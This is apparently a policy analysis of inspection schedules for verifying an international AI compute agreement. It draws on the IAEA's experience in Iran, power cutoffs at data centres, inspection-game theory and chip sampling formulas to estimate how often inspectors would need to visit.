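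Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The IAEA can't verify where 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is, or what condition it is in. The Straits Times reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site. Iran had announced another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that they have never been there and that the plant's exact location remains unconfirmed.

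By 13 November 2026 the IAEA had gone 17 months without being able to check material that it aims to check every month. Its detection time for Iran therefore currently has no upper limit. Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, estimates that a secret plant with 1,000 to 3,000 centrifuges could enrich enough of the surviving uranium for five weapons in 15 to 45 days. The estimate excludes the time needed to build the plant. None of this is evidence that Iran has diverted anything.

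The same could happen with chips. In 17 months, about 1,100 H100s could train a model of GPT-4's size, and a state that already had suitable weights could run them the whole time. An AI agreement would therefore need to treat loss of access alone as a reason to respond, because proof of diversion might not come until long after the state had finished. Governments would also need to decide how long access could be interrupted for an excusable reason, such as a war or a power failure.

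Iran also shows that the response can end the inspections needed for detection. Israel attacked the day after the Board's vote, so force was available far sooner than Security Council action. But the attack drove out the inspectors, and Iran has used it as a reason to keep them out. Brundage observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and that Iran was bombed anyway. The United States and Israel still disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which faster detection would not have settled.

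Lincy and Milhollin, like Baker, nevertheless know of no country that has diverted inspected material and raced to build a weapon. They think the risk of early discovery, isolation and attack probably explains this. A slow official procedure may still deter a government that fears an unofficial response. But this does little to reassure rivals of a nuclear-armed state, because that state can be much more confident that nobody will bomb its data centres.

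### Cutting the power

Inspectors could respond faster at a monitored data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that when all the chips are in one controlled facility, somebody can cut the power to them from a single point. Cutting the power takes seconds. Combined with a power meter, a cutoff could stop an unhidden training run within minutes of its start, fast enough even for a run that takes only four hours.

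The decision would have to be nearly as quick. If inspectors first had to consult a board of governments, a run of 4–20 hours would probably finish before the vote. Governments could instead agree in advance that the power goes off after an alarm and stays off until inspectors have checked the site. At the April 2026 rental price of $2.49 per chip-hour, switching off 100,000 H100s for a day would cost about $6 million in lost computing. That is affordable if false alarms are as rare as in the simulation. A shutdown would be harder to accept where hospitals or emergency services depended on the chips.

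The switch would also have to control every source of electricity, including batteries and generators. xAI ran much of its Memphis cluster on mobile generators, so disconnecting it from the grid would not have been enough. Cutting the power also doesn't erase saved copies of the weights. A state halfway through a training run could copy them and finish the run on hidden chips, if it had enough of them.

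A government that expelled the inspectors could reconnect the supply. Other governments could then respond only with sanctions, sabotage or force, as happened with Iran. They would have only those options from the start if the state had already moved the chips to a site that inspectors don't control.

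## What inspection frequency the intervals imply

Inspectors need time to confirm that chips are missing, and sanctions, sabotage and force take time to organise. The longest acceptable interval between visits is the time diverted chips take to become dangerous minus both delays, and for some violations no interval is short enough.

### Visits on fixed dates

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre at regular intervals and the state knows the dates. The best time to remove chips is just after a visit, because nobody will look again for a whole interval. Once the inspectors find the gap, they have to confirm it, and governments have to act before the state has finished. Therefore

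longest interval between visits = conversion time − confirmation time − response time

The IAEA sets most of its timeliness goals at about the conversion time, which leaves nothing for the last two terms.

The table assumes seven days for confirmation and 30 for the response, though neither is an established value. Inspectors would have to rule out clerical errors, broken servers and lawful transfers, which might take a week if the state cooperated. The IAEA Board found Iran in breach in June 2025 but didn't refer the breach to the Security Council until September 2026, 15 months later and far longer than the 30 days assumed here. However, Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding.

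| Violation | Conversion time | Longest interval | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 145 days | 108 days | 4 |
| New model of GPT-4's size on 10,000 H100s | 58 days | 21 days | 18 |
| Post-training of an existing model | 3 days | none | – |

The 58-day case is the most sensitive to the assumptions. If governments responded in seven days, inspectors could come every 44 days, but if they took 51 days, no interval would be short enough. Diplomacy could easily take that long. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) explain in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* that the IAEA's Board must call on a violator to put matters right "forthwith", and that the agency may ask for the return of material it supplied. Countries that export chips could make similar demands, but a state in the middle of a secret run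 would gain from every day spent discussing them.

These conversion times cover only training. If the state has to move the chips first, each day spent installing them adds a day to the interval. If installation took 19 days, as it did at xAI's Colossus, the 21 days would become 40, though a cautious inspectorate would add only a few days.

If the danger is being overtaken by a rival, the follower's catch-up time replaces conversion time in the formula. In Gan's main example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of a pause and 5.74 months two years later. Subtracting the same 37 days leaves almost 11 months between visits at first and about four and a half later. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the interval between visits is about three months from the start.

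Fixed inspection dates let a state prepare for each visit, which the formula doesn't account for. A state that misuses chips in their declared racks can save its unfinished model the evening before a visit, switch to permitted work and resume after the inspectors leave. A state that has removed chips can try to fill the gaps for a day. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another facility during an inspection and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies. IAEA inspectors sometimes visit several facilities at the same time to counter borrowing.

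### Visits on random dates

If a visit is equally likely on any day, whatever has happened before, the state can't prepare for it. Let g be the longest interval from the fixed-date formula, which is now the time within which a visit has to take place, and let μ be the average number of days between visits. By the Poisson formula, which Gan also uses for the discovery of secret programmes,

chance of a visit in time = 1 − e^(−g ÷ μ)

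Setting this chance to 90% gives μ = g ÷ ln 10, or g ÷ 2.3. For the 145-day run, inspectors would have to visit every 47 days on average, or about eight times a year. For the 58-day run, they would have to visit every nine days, or 40 times a year.

Random timing therefore takes 2.3 times as many visits as a fixed schedule and still fails one time in ten. It is more useful when inspectors can't visit often enough for a fixed schedule to work. Suppose they can visit only once a month and must find the 58-day run within 21 days. A state that starts the day after a visit is certain to escape timely discovery if the dates are fixed, but has a 50% chance of being found in time if they are random. Random visits every nine days on average would also have a 28% chance of falling within a three-day post-training run, although governments would still have no time to stop it.

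### Why unpredictability deters

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied this problem with inspection games, in which an inspector with a limited number of visits faces someone who may gain by breaking the rules. According to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), the inspector aims to deter a violation and, if one happens, to detect it as surely and as early as possible. The best timing for inspections depends on how "early" is defined.

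*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of inspection game. In one, every day of delay counts, so the violator tries to put off detection for as long as possible. *Playing for time* (Avenhaus and Canty, 2005) analyses a game of this kind in which both sides decide as they go along. If the violator can watch the visits and inspectors never overlook anything, k visits spread evenly over a year, plus a final inventory, limit the expected delay before detection to 1 ÷ (k + 1) of a year. With eleven visits, that is about a month. Random dates don't shorten the delay in this game, because a violator who starts just after a visit still waits as long, on average, for the next one.

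In other games there is a deadline, and discovery after it is worthless. Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus (2001), in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, introduced this critical time, which Avenhaus and Krieger trace to the IAEA's conversion times. The year consists of L periods, each as long as the critical time. The inspector makes k visits, at most one at the end of each period, and the violator chooses when to start. If some periods were less likely to end with a visit, the violator would choose one of those. The inspector therefore does best to give every period the same chance, k ÷ L. If β is the chance that a visit overlooks the violation, then

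chance of timely discovery = (1 − β) × k ÷ L

If inspectors follow a fixed schedule with fewer visits than periods, some periods have no visit, and a state that knows the schedule can cheat during one of them. Unpredictable visits deter cheating because any period might include one.

To find out how many visits are enough, compare what the state gains from an undiscovered violation with what it loses if inspectors discover it in time, both measured against complying. Complying is the better choice if

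chance of timely discovery > 1 ÷ (1 + loss ÷ gain)

The 58-day run allows 21 days, and a year has 17 full periods of that length. If inspectors overlook nothing, the formula gives these numbers:

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of discovery needed | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 13 |
| Equal | 50% | 9 |
| Three times | 25% | 5 |
| Nine times | 10% | 2 |

Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate the rule with a night watchman. A burglar needs 15 minutes to steal a work of art, and a 12-hour shift has 48 such periods. If the burglar would lose three times as much if caught as he would gain if he succeeded, 12 rounds a night, or one an hour on average, are enough to deter him, provided he can't predict them. Gan's 32% follows from the same rule. In his game the violator stands to gain 0.7 and lose 1.5, so six visits a year would deter a 58-day run.

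For a 90% chance of discovery, inspectors would need 16 visits a year in this game, compared with 40 at completely random times. They need fewer because they never visit twice within the same three weeks. An inspectorate could set possible dates 21 days apart and draw lots before each one to decide whether to visit. It should draw separately each time, because a state that knew the yearly total could tell when the inspectors had used up their visits. But a violation lasting less than 21 days can fit between two dates, whereas completely random visits might catch it.

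States may also take chips in small lots. *Recursive inspection games* covers a violator who steals repeatedly, for instance until he has enough nuclear material for a bomb. Under the paper's assumptions, the inspector's best strategy doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded. That would help chip inspectors, who couldn't know how many chips a state had already hidden.

In these models, a few visits are enough to deter a state, but only if it would lose much more by being caught than it would gain by succeeding. Nobody can measure either amount, and a government that expected a decisive advantage from its secret AI model might value success far above any likely punishment. Deterrence also fails if inspections are poor. When the gain and loss are equal, inspectors who miss more than half of all violations can't deter a state however often they visit.

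False alarms make complying less attractive, because each visit could end in a false accusation against an innocent state. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which gain and loss are equal, inspectors overlook one violation in 16, and a quarter of visits to an innocent state end in a false accusation. The harm to the state from each false accusation is about a twentieth of what it could gain by cheating. By their formulas, deterring the state over 50 periods takes 33 visits, compared with 27 without false alarms. Over 120 periods, no number of visits deters it. Counting chips should produce far fewer false alarms, but an inspectorate that relied on power meters or missing signals would have to monitor its false-alarm rate.

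### How the IAEA uses surprise

INFCIRC/153 already allows the IAEA to supplement announced visits with some routine inspections made without notice and chosen by random sampling. The IAEA developed short-notice random inspections for plants that make reactor fuel. These plants constantly ship material to other sites, so inspectors who come on announced dates miss most shipments, and plants could lend each other material to pass a count.

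To solve this, the plant sends its operating data to an electronic mailbox almost as soon as events happen, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random dates to compare the plant with the latest entries. The operator has to file the data before knowing whether anyone will come, so any false entry risks detection. A few visits can therefore cover all domestic shipments. The agency also has short-notice access to the machine halls of some centrifuge plants, under rules that protect the technology.

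A data centre could use the same method. Its operator would file the serial number, location and declared work of every chip each day, and inspectors would check a sample of that day's list. They would have to give very short notice, because a government that took a week to issue their visas could use that time to put dummy servers in the racks. When the IAEA plans inspections in a country, it considers whether conditions there allow short-notice visits.

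### Checking a sample of the chips

Inspectors don't have to check every chip on every visit. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1 ÷ D))

where N is the number of items in stock, D the number missing and β the acceptable chance of overlooking the loss. If 1,000 chips are missing from a stock of 100,000, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of noticing. If 100 are missing from 10,000, it takes 296. The size of the stock hardly matters as long as the missing share is the same, in this case 1%. About 30 checks are enough if 10% are missing, but a loss of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

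The sample should therefore be large enough to detect the diversion of a dangerous number of chips. The 58-day run needs 10,000 chips. If they were all taken from a single site with 100,000, a tenth of the stock would be missing, and inspectors could finish the necessary 30 checks in a day. If they were taken from a national stock of 10 million, one chip in a thousand would be missing, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips drawn from sites all over the country within each interval.

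The formula assumes that an inspector who picks a missing chip will notice it is missing. If dummies fooled inspectors half the time, they would need about 600 checks instead of 300 for the same 95% chance of detection. If dummies always fooled them, as prosecutors allege happened to Super Micro's compliance team, no sample would be large enough. Inspectors also have to open the servers, because a server with four of its eight chips removed would still look complete from outside. The IAEA's term for an item missing only some of its material is a "partial defect".

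An imperfect check shortens the intervals only slightly. If each visit has a 95% chance of revealing the loss, the average interval between random visits falls from 47 to 45 days for the 145-day run, and from 9.1 to 8.7 days for the 58-day run. On a fixed schedule, one timely visit has a 95% chance of revealing the loss instead of being certain to. Checking 600 chips instead of 300 would raise that chance to 99.7%, and would probably cost much less than a second visit. Sampling is therefore the easy part of an inspection, provided the test can distinguish a real chip from a dummy.

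### How soon the schedule expires

Better algorithms shorten the training run, but they don't help governments to confirm findings or respond any faster. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, then

longest interval after t years = (conversion time today ÷ r^t) − 37 days

Because the 37 days stay the same, the interval shrinks much faster than the run does. The table shows the interval in days for threefold and sixfold yearly progress.

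| Months after the start | 145-day run, threefold | 145-day run, sixfold | 58-day run, threefold | 58-day run, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 108 | 108 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 73 | 56 | 7 | none |
| 6 | 47 | 22 | none | none |
| 9 | 27 | 1 | none | none |
| 12 | 11 | none | none | none |

If algorithms improve threefold a year, the 58-day run would take only 37 days after about five months. Governments need all 37 days to act, which leaves no time between inspections. At sixfold a year, this would happen after about three months. The 145-day run would reach the same point after about 15 months at the slower rate or nine at the faster one. An agreement that slowed research on algorithms would keep its inspection schedule for longer.

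Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system that has the legal authority to expand quickly. He notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range ones. But governments greatly strengthened the IAEA's inspections only after Iraq had come close to building a weapon despite them. If an inspection schedule expires within months, governments can't wait for a similar shock before strengthening it. The treaty would have to allow for more frequent visits from the start, and negotiators would need to have an alternative ready for when visits stop working.

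### When no interval works

The options are to watch the chips continuously, respond faster, allow states fewer chips outside monitored sites, or protect model weights. The table shows, in days, how some of these changes affect the longest interval between inspections.

| Change | 145-day run | 58-day run | 3-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (7 days to confirm, 30 to respond) | 108 | 21 | none |
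| Confirmation in 1 day | 114 | 27 | none |
| Response in 7 days | 131 | 44 | none |
| Confirmation and response in 1 day each | 143 | 56 | 1 |
| Half as many chips for the violator | 253 | 79 | none |

Continuous monitoring removes the wait for the next visit but not the other delays. If those total 37 days, it can stop only violations that take longer. For the 58-day run, it is useful in the first months of an agreement, when the permitted interval between visits shrinks from three weeks to a few days and visits become impractical. After that, governments would learn of the violation immediately but still act too late. Instruments might cut the confirmation time to a day, but at threefold progress that would extend this useful period only from five months to about seven. INFCIRC/153 allows continuous inspection of plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium,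 and according to the IAEA this doesn't always require an inspector to be present.

A faster response helps more. If governments could act within a week, visits could protect against the 58-day run for about 15 months instead of five, at threefold progress. Stopping the three-day run requires both continuous monitoring and a response within hours, which in practice means a power cut-off that governments have agreed in advance. This combination suits post-training and short training runs in declared data centres. It can't stop a state from using chips it has already moved, unless the chips contain locks that still work after the move.

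It also can't stop a government that expels the inspectors and reconnects the power. Carlson and colleagues quote a 1945 declaration in which the American, British and Canadian leaders conceded that no safeguards could by themselves stop "a nation bent on aggression".

Limiting the chips a state has outside monitored sites slows training. This approach suits the two runs that produce a new model. A model of GPT-4's size takes about 580,000 H100-days to train, and with 37 days of delay, monthly visits are enough only if the run lasts at least 67 days. Inspectors would therefore have to be sure that the state couldn't secretly use more than about 8,600 H100s, including any it hid before the agreement. For monthly visits to still be enough two years later, the limit would have to fall to about 960 if progress is threefold a year, or 240 if it is sixfold. These limits would be hard to meet, since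 Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips worldwide to remain untraced even after further work.

The same approach is much less useful against post-training. Post-training DeepSeek-R1 from its base model took about 6,100 chip-days. To make that take 37 days, inspectors would have to limit the state to about 165 chips, or some 20 servers. Keeping the state from getting the base model would work better.

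Protecting model weights helps against the three-day run because a state without a suitable model has to train one first. If that takes 58 days, visits every three weeks can work again, at least for a few months. The weights have to be protected before any chips go missing, and this works only for unpublished models. The United States and China could order their own developers to hand over weights, so the weights would have to stay inside monitored data centres, under a lock that neither government could open alone.

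Against a published model, inspectors could limit only how many copies a state runs, by limiting how many chips it has outside their control.
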